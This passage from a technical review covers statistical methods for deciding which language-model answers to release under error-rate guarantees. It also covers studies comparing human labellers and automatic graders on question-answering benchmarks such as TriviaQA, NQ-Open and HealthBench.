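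The experiment also included a simple alternative without calibration, which released an answer if the model's P(True) was at least 1 minus the target (0.95 for a 5 per cent target). This would work if the probabilities were accurate, but both models were overconfident. The FDR exceeded the target on TriviaQA, and at every target tested on CoQA. The alternative also had lower power than Conformal Alignment despite its higher error rate, so both its ranking of the answers and its threshold were worse.

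Gui and colleagues trained predictors on one signal at a time to find the most informative ones. P(True) and the number of different meanings among the samples gave the least power. The best signals measured an answer's word overlap with the other sampled answers. This is surprising because Lin and colleagues found that entailment models generally compared answers better than word overlap did. One possible reason is that the labels here also depended on word overlap, which could favour these signals. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because word-overlap signals were also the strongest on chest X-ray reports, where the labels came from comparing medical findings.

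A few hundred labelled answers were enough for fairly high power. Of 500 labelled answers, only 150 are used for calibration. Increasing the number of labelled answers from 100 to 2,000 raised power slightly, mostly at strict error targets, and made the results vary less between repetitions. Gui and colleagues recommend using 30 to 50 per cent of the labelled answers to train the predictor.

Strict targets need more labels because the size of the calibration set limits how small a p-value can be. With 100 labelled answers, 30 are used for calibration, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.032. For a batch of 500 and a target of 5 per cent, the k-th limit reaches 0.032 only when k is 323, so the system must release at least 323 answers or none. With 2,000 labelled answers, 600 are used for calibration, and the minimum falls to 17.

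### Reusing labels and answering in real time

Conformal Alignment uses each labelled answer for either training or calibration. Adaptive conformal selection, introduced in *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses some of them for both. It first ranks the calibration answers and the new answers together. It then removes the lowest-ranked answer, reveals its label if it is a calibration answer, and estimates the share of wrong answers among the remaining new ones. It repeats these steps until the estimate meets the target, then releases the remaining new answers.

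With a fixed ranking, this procedure gives the same result as Conformal Alignment. The adaptive version retrains the predictor on the labels revealed so far, then reorders the remaining answers. The guarantee still holds because the predictor has no access to the labels of the remaining calibration answers. Another variant also trains the predictor on new answers that the system has rejected and sent to people for labelling.

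The experiments used the same two datasets, two models and ROUGE-L rule as Conformal Alignment, with 1,000 test questions and 200 repetitions. The FDR stayed within the target, and power was consistently higher than with the one-step method. The gain was largest when labels were few and the predictor needed a lot of training data. Labels for rejected answers raised power further, although the researchers used ROUGE-L labels to simulate human labellers.

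Part of the gain may come from how the data were split. The researchers used 10 per cent of the labelled answers for initial training, well below the 30 to 50 per cent recommended for Conformal Alignment. With 100 labelled answers, the predictor starts with only ten examples, which handicaps a method that trains once much more than one that keeps retraining.

Conformal Alignment also needs the whole batch before it can decide which answers to release. Applying it again each time a question arrives can reverse earlier decisions. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with a target of 0.1. The first answer has a p-value of 0.1, which is within its limit, so the system releases it. The second has a p-value of 0.2. With two answers in the batch, the limit is 0.05 for the smaller p-value and 0.1 for the larger, so neither answer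 passes and the system would have to take back the first, which it can't do if the user has already read it.

Their online method never withdraws an answer, but it can later release one it first held back. It replaces the factor 1/m in the limits with a weight for each question. The weights add up to no more than 1, however many questions arrive. The limit for an answer is the target times the answer's weight times the number of answers released. In the main experiments, the first weight was 0.01 and each later weight was 1 per cent smaller than the one before. At a target of 0.1, the first answer therefore needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to pass alone, but its limit rises as the method releases more answers.

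Liu and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and CoQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat and the default settings of Conformal Alignment, including its label rule. They used 400 answers for training, 400 for calibration and 200 for testing. On TriviaQA, the average error was below the target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. The method assumes that the system gets no feedback on its answers. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses feedback to update the calibration set after each question.

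### What an average leaves open

The FDR is an average over many imaginary repetitions, each with a new calibration set and a new batch of questions. A system whose released answers are all correct in nine batches out of ten and all wrong in the tenth has an FDR of 10 per cent. Batches with no released answers lower the average because they count as having no errors. If a system releases nothing in half of the batches and 10 per cent of its released answers are wrong in each of the others, its FDR is 5 per cent.

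The actual error rate for a single calibration set and batch may differ from the target. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, measured by how much for a closely related method, Conformal Labeling. They repeated the selection 1,000 times on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, with the open model Qwen3-32B and a target of 10 per cent.

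| Calibration answers | Repetitions above the 10 per cent target | Error rate that 90 per cent of repetitions stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 45% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 46% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.4% |

With more calibration data, error rates exceeded the target slightly more often, but by much less. This is expected when the average is close to the target, because individual results cluster around it and almost half are above it. With 1,000 calibration answers, a user could expect an error rate near 10 per cent, but not one that always stays below 10 per cent. These batches were large, and chance alone would make error rates vary more in small ones.

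The average can also hide differences between kinds of question. In the same setting, Huang and colleagues found that the error rate for questions about machine learning exceeded 10 per cent, even though the overall rate was within the target. Calibrating each subject separately fixed this, but it requires labelled answers for every subject.

These findings are informative about Conformal Alignment because the two methods have almost the same selection rule. Conformal Labeling divides by the number of wrong calibration answers plus one, while Conformal Alignment divides by the total number of calibration answers plus one. In the earlier example, leaving aside a random adjustment, the p-values become 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. None of these would pass at a target of 0.2, so the method multiplies the target by 20/5 to get 0.8. The limits are then 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.80, and the system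 releases the same four answers as before because the larger p-values and the larger target cancel out. The only remaining difference is that Conformal Labeling replaces the 1 in the numerator of the p-value with a random number between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues describe the correction as an advantage over Conformal Alignment, and report large gains over the uncorrected Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. On one set of maths problems, for example, power rose from 0.4 to 95 per cent. But the uncorrected procedure in that comparison used the larger p-values, so the result does not show a gain over Conformal Alignment. The practical difference is that Conformal Labeling uses a confidence signal directly instead of training a predictor, which leaves all the labelled answers for calibration.

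Conformal Labeling tests language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, maths problems and programming tasks, where answers can be checked without comparing their wording with a key. It does not use TriviaQA or CoQA. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B got 21 per cent of the questions wrong. With an error target of 10 per cent, the system released 72 per cent of the answers, including 83 per cent of the correct ones. On one set of programming tasks, a smaller Qwen model had an error rate of 2.3 per cent. This was already below the 5 per cent target, so the system released every answer.

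### Limits that hold with high probability

Some researchers prefer to limit the selective risk, which is the chance that an answer is wrong given that it passes the threshold. Over repeated batches, this is the expected number of wrong answers released divided by the expected number of answers released, or E[V]/E[R]. The FDR instead averages the error rates of the batches, so each batch has the same weight however many answers it releases. Suppose half of all batches release one answer, which is wrong, and the other half release 99 answers, all correct. The FDR is then 50 per cent, but the selective risk is 1 per cent.

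*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) limits the selective risk with high probability. The user chooses a maximum risk, such as 10 per cent, and a confidence level, such as 95 per cent. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many calibration answers pass and how many of those are wrong. It then computes a Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit for an unknown proportion. If 100 calibration answers pass and ten are wrong, the observed error rate is 10 per cent, but the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 16 per cent. The method chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound does not exceed the maximum risk.

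Because of this margin, strict error limits require many calibration answers. Even if every calibration answer above the threshold is correct, there must be at least 59 of them before the bound falls below 5 per cent. The bound also applies only to one threshold chosen in advance. Searching many thresholds in the same data makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. An older method by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv allows for this by making each bound stricter, which further reduces statistical power.

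COIN's guarantee is stronger than Conformal Alignment's in one respect: it holds for most individual calibration sets, not just on average across them. Wang and colleagues call the controlled quantity the FDR, but it is the selective risk of the chosen threshold. The guarantee does not limit the error rate in any particular batch. If the true risk is exactly 10 per cent and the system releases 20 answers, more than two will be wrong about a third of the time.

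Wang and colleagues tested COIN with five language models on TriviaQA and the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA. They report that COIN kept the error rate within the limit and released more correct answers than Conformal Alignment. They attribute the difference to Conformal Alignment's use of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which they say rejects many correct answers. The result is surprising because a limit that must hold with high probability needs a safety margin that a limit on the average error rate does not. The two methods also differ in their confidence signals and in how they use the labelled data, either of which could contribute to the gap.

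Comparisons that keep the model's answers and the confidence signal fixed suggest that the margin reduces power. Huang and colleagues compared Conformal Labeling with Geifman and El-Yaniv's high-probability method, using Qwen3-32B and an error limit of 10 per cent. On MMLU, power was 83 per cent for Conformal Labeling and 76 per cent for the high-probability method. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the figures were 52 and 22 per cent. The high-probability method's average error rates were 7.6 per cent on MMLU and 4.6 per cent on MedMCQA, well below the limit.

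Lin and Dong (2026) looked for a compromise in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. They build on an earlier method, LEC, which turns the limit on selective risk into a running total. With a limit of 15 per cent, each wrong answer above the threshold adds 0.85 to the total and each correct one subtracts 0.15, so it takes six correct answers to make up for one wrong answer. If the total is zero or less, at most 15 per cent of the answers above the threshold are wrong.

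The total can go up and down as the threshold moves, and a threshold may pass by luck while slightly stricter ones fail. Lin and Dong therefore accept a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, and they add a small safety margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, so only experiments can show how well the method works with a real one.

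They tested it on CoQA and MedMCQA with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept CoQA's questions but changed the label rule, counting an answer as correct if its token F1, another measure of word overlap, was at least 0.5 against any reference answer. The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on CoQA, with a limit of 15 per cent and 100 random splits into calibration and test questions.

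| How the threshold was set | Average error rate | Power | Splits above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate in the calibration set, no margin | 16.6% | 68% | 67% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 57% | 27% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 14.5% | 53% | 14% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound, as in COIN | 12.6% | 45% | 3% |

The observed error rate alone is a poor guide, because the search tends to pick thresholds that happen to look good in the calibration set. In the other three rows, the methods that exceed the limit in fewer splits also accept fewer correct answers. The comparison does not include Conformal Alignment. The order of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the paper is inconsistent about the size of some gains. Its introduction says that the new method accepts 6 percentage points more of the CoQA answers than a looser type of confidence bound, but its detailed results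 show a difference of 12 to 13 points.

A larger calibration set helped here too. Averaged over the two models, the share of CoQA splits above the limit fell from 26 per cent with 100 calibration answers to 12 per cent with 1,500. Over the same range, the share of answers the system released rose from 31 to 48 per cent. When Lin and Dong lowered the limit to 5 per cent, the system released only 12 per cent of the CoQA answers. In 16 per cent of the splits no threshold passed, so the system withheld every answer.

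## Studies in which people label the answers

Software produced the labels in every TriviaQA and CoQA experiment described so far, which is normal practice. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found six that used human labels. They count the other 61 as relying on software, and only 14 of those had checked the software against human judgment. The studies that use people differ in what they show the labellers and what they ask them, and both choices affect the labels.

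### What labellers see and how they decide

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave labellers a question and an answer and let them search the web for evidence, but did not show them the reference answers. Wang and colleagues asked labellers to judge each answer against the reference answers. Ilia and Aziz did the same, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained at least one reference answer.

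In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), physicians were given the answer key as guidance but judged each answer on its medical accuracy. For example, if the key is "vitamin K", the chemical name phylloquinone counts as correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians saw a question, an answer and a book of definitions and examples, but no reference answer.

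Labellers also need rules for answers that are only partly right. Wang and colleagues mark an answer wrong if it gives one name when the question asks for four, or if it contains a spelling mistake. They accept "1840s" for when a term was first used and "Canada" for where a series was filmed, unless the question calls for more detail. If a correct answer comes with a false explanation, they ignore the explanation. Ilia and Aziz also ignore extra claims unless they are nonsensical, but Philipp and colleagues count an answer as incorrect if any part of it is false. An answer that correctly names vitamin K and then adds a false claim about it would therefore get opposite labels in different studies.

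Ilia and Aziz count a refusal, or a reply such as "I don't know", as wrong. This rule can penalize confidence signals that measure agreement among sampled answers. If a model refuses in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, so the refusal counts as a very confident wrong answer.

Kamalloo and colleagues had two people label each answer and a third settle disagreements. Wang and colleagues had one person label each answer and a second person label a sample. They assigned different people to different systems, so a gap between two systems' results may partly reflect a stricter labeller. *ORCA* (2025), which covers questions about audio recordings, keeps the spread of the labellers' judgments instead of taking a majority vote.

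In the Kamalloo, Wang, Ilia and Philipp studies, all the labellers were co-authors. Their labels show how researchers or doctors apply written instructions, and ordinary users may accept different answers.

### The NQ-Open study of 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610-question NQ-Open test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and answered without looking anything up. One version received only the question, and the other also received 64 example questions with answers. The systems often gave the same answer, which left 1,490 distinct answers to label.

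The two labellers did not know which system produced an answer, or whether it was the reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6 per cent). After the third labeller voted, Kamalloo and colleagues added the accepted answers to the key and recalculated each system's accuracy. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the 12 systems. BEM is a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers. The two LLM judges were given the question, the key and the answer.

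| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, with examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT without examples came last by exact match, at 12.6 per cent, but scored 71.4 per cent by human label, level with a system that had scored 52.8 per cent by exact match. InstructGPT with examples rose from second-last by exact match to first by human label. It led the next two systems by only eight questions, so its first place is uncertain, but the sample is easily large enough to show that exact match had badly underrated both versions. The ranking of the 12 systems by exact match had a correlation of 0.23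 with the human ranking, compared with 0.79 for the ranking by GPT-4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as the key, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Another 21 per cent answered questions that have a list of right answers, and 15 per cent were either more precise or less precise than the key, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the fiftieth star was added to the United States flag. Most of the rest involved ambiguous questions or faulty keys.

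The automatic judges also accepted some answers that people had rejected. People marked 86 answers wrong when InstructGPT was given no examples, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted nine. This helps explain why InstructGPT's judgments put the version without examples nine points ahead of the version with examples, when it was four points behind according to human labels.

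InstructGPT described in convincing detail how Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. Kamalloo and colleagues count this answer as wrong because Nicholson won in 1976, but the award was for a film released in 1975, so another labeller might have accepted it.

### How kappa measures agreement

Two labellers will agree on some answers by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

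Chance agreement is how often the labellers would agree if each gave the same number of "correct" labels at random. Suppose two people agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each marks 50 answers correct, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80. If each marks 90 answers correct, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

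In the study by Philipp and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed on 89 per cent of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 83 per cent of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66. The small model got only about 14 per cent of its answers right, so two physicians who marked almost every answer as wrong would often have agreed by chance. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between tests with very different shares of correct answers.

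### Agreement with and without the answer key

The table compares two instructions given to labellers. One was to judge whether an answer was true, using a search engine, and the other was to judge whether it was correct according to the answer key.

| Study | Questions | Standard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamalloo and colleagues | NQ-Open | Truth | 0.73 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | CuratedTREC 2002 | Truth | 0.84 |
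| Wang and colleagues | NQ-Open, filtered | Key | 0.86–0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | TriviaQA, filtered | Key | 0.97–1.00 |
| Ilia and Aziz | TriviaQA | Key | 0.88 |
| Ilia and Aziz | AmbigQA, ambiguous questions | Key | 0.75 |

On NQ-Open, agreement was clearly higher when labellers had the answer key. They only had to decide whether two texts gave the same answer, whereas labellers with a search engine had to interpret the question, find evidence and decide whether to trust it.

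The two studies also differed in ways other than the instruction. Wang and colleagues removed 590 of the 3,610 questions because the right answer changes over time or the answer key was unusable. Kamalloo and colleagues kept such questions in their sample. They also labelled each distinct answer once, so an easy answer that ten systems gave counted as one agreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on 500 answers from each system, so the same easy answer could count five times. Their labellers also followed more detailed written rules.

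The result on CuratedTREC suggests that agreement depends heavily on the choice of questions. Its 444 questions come from a question-answering contest held in 2002, and its makers had already discarded ambiguous and outdated ones. Kamalloo and colleagues used the same labelling procedure as before, and the share of disagreements fell from 13.6 to 8.0 per cent. The kappa was 0.84, close to the lowest figure that Wang and colleagues reported on NQ-Open. Much of the gap in agreement between the two instructions may therefore come from the questions. To measure the effect of the instruction alone, researchers would have to have people label the same answers under each instruction.

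Higher agreement would not make the labels more accurate. Kappa measures whether people apply the same standard, and an answer key gives them the same standard even when the key is wrong. In the Hall of Fame example, the key wrongly names John Fitch, so two careful labellers will agree in rejecting the correct answer, "Thomas Edison". Labellers with a search engine can also share an error if they find the same mistaken page, but they have a chance to discover that Edison is right.

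### Questions that divide labellers

Kamalloo and colleagues traced most of their 202 disagreements to three kinds of question. Ambiguous questions leave out something the answer depends on, as in "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain". List questions have several right answers, as in "who dies in the lost city of z", and labellers have to decide whether one name is enough. Time-dependent questions, such as one about the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, have different answers in different years.

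Other studies also find that people agree less when labelling answers to ambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz had the same two people label answers from the same model under the same rules, and kappa was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Each set had only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), people checked a new dataset's answers against Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. Kappa was 0.77 for unambiguous questions and 0.53 for ambiguous ones. The labellers judged about 91 per cent of the answers correct in both groups, so a difference in chance agreement cannot explain the drop.

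The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment recorded whether a model's response met one criterion, such as giving suitable advice about emergency care. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

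Other physicians had already noted which conversations involved uncertainty. Compared with conversations without uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer questions could therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

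Strict or lenient individuals also had little effect on disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to single cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict it well from the wording, the topic or the medical specialty. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and split over borderline ones. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because the same votes determine both how good a response looks and whether the physicians disagreed.

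### Physicians as labellers

Philipp and colleagues took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use, and collected answers from five language models. Ten physicians labelled the 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten labelled the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians labelled the answers to each of the other 3,600, and if any answer lacked a majority, the tenth physician labelled all five answers to that question.

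This extra vote settled 92 per cent of the open cases but created 120 new ties. A tie could arise when one physician had marked an answer correct, another had abstained and the tenth marked it incorrect. In the end, 2 per cent of the answers had no label.

Pairs of physicians agreed on 84 per cent of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. The questions were harder to label than a random sample, because the researchers chose 80 per cent of them from those where no model reproduced the answer key verbatim. The typical physician abstained on 3 per cent of the answers to the easiest questions and 14 per cent of the answers to the hardest. Each physician agreed more with the majority of the other nine (kappa 0.71) than with a single colleague, so a pooled label is a steadier standard than one expert's opinion.

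Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they judge one sentence at a time. They hired six physicians at $25 an hour to assess 300 answers to real patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. A third of the answers came from doctors and the rest from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Kappa for correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.90 for sentences. (They used a version of kappa that assumes chance labels spread evenly over the categories, so these figures are not comparable with those above.)

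Judging answers by sentence also affected the correctness scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 when physicians judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians who judge a whole answer give it credit for length, and the doctors' answers were the shortest. However, labels on single sentences don't show what an answer has left out. Agreement on whether an answer was relevant to the question also fell from 0.71 to about 0.3 when physicians judged by sentence.

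Physicians took 239 seconds on average to judge a whole answer and 460 seconds to judge up to six of its sentences. At $25 an hour, having three physicians judge each answer cost about $5 for whole answers and $9.60 for sentences. Judging only three sentences per answer gave similar results for about half the work. *ProMedical* (2026) paid its ten physicians a similar rate, $4 per case. Specialists can cost far more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

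These costs are manageable for some of the methods in the previous section. Conformal Alignment reached fairly high power with a few hundred labelled answers, and 500 answers at $5 each would cost $2,500. Labelling trivia answers does not require physicians, but at the same price, labelling answers to all 8,000 TriviaQA questions in that experiment would cost $40,000.

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between labelling more answers and getting more labels for each one, and the evidence on which is better conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), on machine translation, found that rating many texts once each ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons of two models could be more reproducible with fewer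 items and as many as 100 ratings for each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also supports using many raters. On one set of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits. Judgments of safety depend more on opinion than judgments of most trivia answers do, so factual questions probably need fewer labellers, with extra ones reserved for ambiguous or borderline cases.

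## Studies that check automatic labels against human labels

A grader is a program that produces proxy labels. Researchers can check these labels by having people label some of the same answers and counting the disagreements.

### How graders work

Exact match is the strictest rule, although the version Ilia and Aziz use ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces. A looser version accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, which suits models that answer in sentences.

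Wang and colleagues show that this looser rule can reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. It rejects "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010" if the key is "8 September 2010". It accepts a sentence that mentions F. Scott Fitzgerald only as a friend of Ernest Hemingway if the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

Token F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer, in any order. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-L usually uses the same formula but counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts. If there are several references, the program keeps the highest score.

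Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the grader measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. BERTScore does this word by word, pairing each word with the most similar word in the other text and averaging the similarities. These methods can recognise synonyms, but Hoche and colleagues found that they can also give high scores to texts that differ only in the key fact.

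All of these scores need a cut-off to become yes-or-no labels. An LLM judge gives the label directly, but that label depends on the model and the prompt. Under Ilia and Aziz's prompt, for example, an answer counts as correct if it matches the meaning of any one reference answer.

### What a ROUGE-L cut-off accepts and rejects

Suppose an answer has n words, the key has k words, and the longest sequence they share has L words. Precision is L/n and recall is L/k, so the score is:

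ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + k)

With a one-word key, L is at most 1, so the score is at most 2/(n + 1). If the key is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 2/4, or 0.50, and passes the common cut-off of 0.3. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 2/7, or 0.29, so it fails. Any answer of six or more words fails against a one-word key, even if it is right.

Longer keys allow longer answers. L can't exceed k, so an answer can reach a cut-off c only if n is at most k × (2/c − 1). The table shows the most words an answer can have and still pass.

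| Cut-off | One-word key | Two-word key | Three-word key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 38 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

This probably helps explain why Ilia and Aziz found that a cut-off of 0.1 matched human labels better than 0.3 on TriviaQA. The length limit has little effect when a model answers in a word or two, but it rejects many correct answers from chat models that reply in full sentences.

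A wrong answer can pass if it shares enough words with the key. "9 September 2010" has two of the three words in "8 September 2010", so its ROUGE-L score is 0.67. The right date in American order, "September 8, 2010", also scores 0.67, because only two of its words are in the same order as in the key. A stricter cut-off of 0.7 would reject both dates, and no ROUGE-L cut-off can separate them. Token F1 can, because it ignores order and gives the American version a score of 1 once punctuation is removed. But the cut-off would have to be above 0.67 to reject the wrong date, and it would then also reject the correct answer "It is Paris", which scores 0.50.

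### Which graders researchers use

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, dated from 2020 to March 2026, from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Of these, 26 used LLM judges as graders, 19 used word-overlap scores, 14 used exact or near-exact matching and 11 used similarity of meaning. Some papers used more than one.

Ilia and Aziz count 61 papers (91 per cent) as relying on software, including seven whose grader they could not identify. None of the listed papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge, but all four from 2026 did.

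Papers that use the same score often choose different cut-offs. The survey lists ROUGE cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 0.67, so it counts as correct with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with 0.7.

To support their use of Llama-3-70B as a judge, Hamidieh and colleagues cited the finding of Santilli and colleagues that LLM judges are the most reliable graders for this purpose. Ilia and Aziz argue that such a citation can't replace a new check, because a grader's accuracy varies with the dataset and with the model that wrote the answers.

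### A large check from 2023

Wang and colleagues published their labels as EVOUNA, a dataset that remains one of the largest checks of graders on short factual answers. They asked five systems 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, mostly in April 2023, and collected 24,790 answers. One system, FiD, read 100 retrieved passages and wrote a short answer. The others were GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could search the web.

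The researchers compared four automatic graders with the human labels. One was exact match for FiD and, for the other systems, a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the text of the answer key. Two others, BERTScore with a cut-off of 0.5 and BLEURT, rate how close two texts are. The last was GPT-3.5 as an LLM judge with the answer key. A second person also labelled 500 answers from each system on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of labels from each grader and from the second person that agreed with the first person's.

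| Dataset and system | Matching | BERTScore | BLEURT | GPT-3.5 judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: FiD | 89.7 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 69.5 | 95.5 |
| TriviaQA: FiD | 91.8 | 65.5 | 88.1 | 95.7 | 100 |
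| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 99.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 99.8 |
| Bing Chat | 89.8 | 80.4 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 99.8 |

(The paper prints 93.5 for BERTScore on ChatGPT-4's TriviaQA answers. Its other figures for the same answers imply about 83.5, so the printed number is probably a typing error.)

The second person agreed with the first more often than any automatic grader did on every set of answers. Simple matching did about as well as the LLM judge for most systems and much better for Bing Chat. BERTScore was usually the worst grader.

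The graders also differed in how often they made each kind of error. Matching wrongly rejected 14.7 per cent of all the Natural Questions answers and wrongly accepted 1.1 per cent. The LLM judge wrongly rejected 14.3 per cent and wrongly accepted 3.3 per cent. BERTScore wrongly rejected 14.0 per cent and wrongly accepted 14.8 per cent.

The LLM judge made enough errors to reverse the ranking of the systems. According to the human labels, Bing Chat had the highest accuracy on Natural Questions, at 79.9 per cent, and FiD was fourth, at 68.9 per cent. The judge's labels put FiD first, at 67.3 per cent, and Bing Chat last, at 54.1 per cent. The paper gives two sets of human scores, and the set used here is the one that fits its other results. Kamalloo and colleagues found a similar reversal with exact match.

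The judge's main weakness was long answers. It agreed with people on 90 per cent of answers of up to 35 tokens, 71 per cent of those with 36 to 70, and 40 per cent of those in the longest group, with more than 175. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. Length may not be the only cause, because Bing Chat's answers, which averaged 49.7 tokens compared with 4.8 for FiD's, also had unusual formatting and extra information.

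Changing the prompt helped in some cases. When Wang and colleagues told the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict, agreement on Bing Chat's Natural Questions answers rose from 69.5 to 80.4 per cent, but agreement on FiD's short answers fell from 93.6 to 90.2 per cent. Asking for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards lowered agreement on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6 per cent.

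### Newer judges with an answer key

Checks published in 2026 use much newer judges. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) covers questions about medical images, *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) covers questions about long videos, and *AMA-Bench* (2026) covers questions about the records of AI agents' past actions. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses Brazilian university entrance exams, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) uses questions about legislation. Each judge had a reference answer or, for the exams, a list of marking criteria.

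| Study | Judge | What people checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adapt or Calibrate?* | GPT-5-mini | 200 answers, one person | 96.5% |
| *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* | Qwen3.6-35B | 300 verdicts, two people | 95.8% |
| *AMA-Bench* | Qwen3-32B | 300 answers, at least two people | 92.7% |
| *BLUEX v2* | Sabiá | 200 exam criteria, two people | 89.5% and 87.0% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | An LLM judge | GPT-4o's answers, two people | 88.3% |

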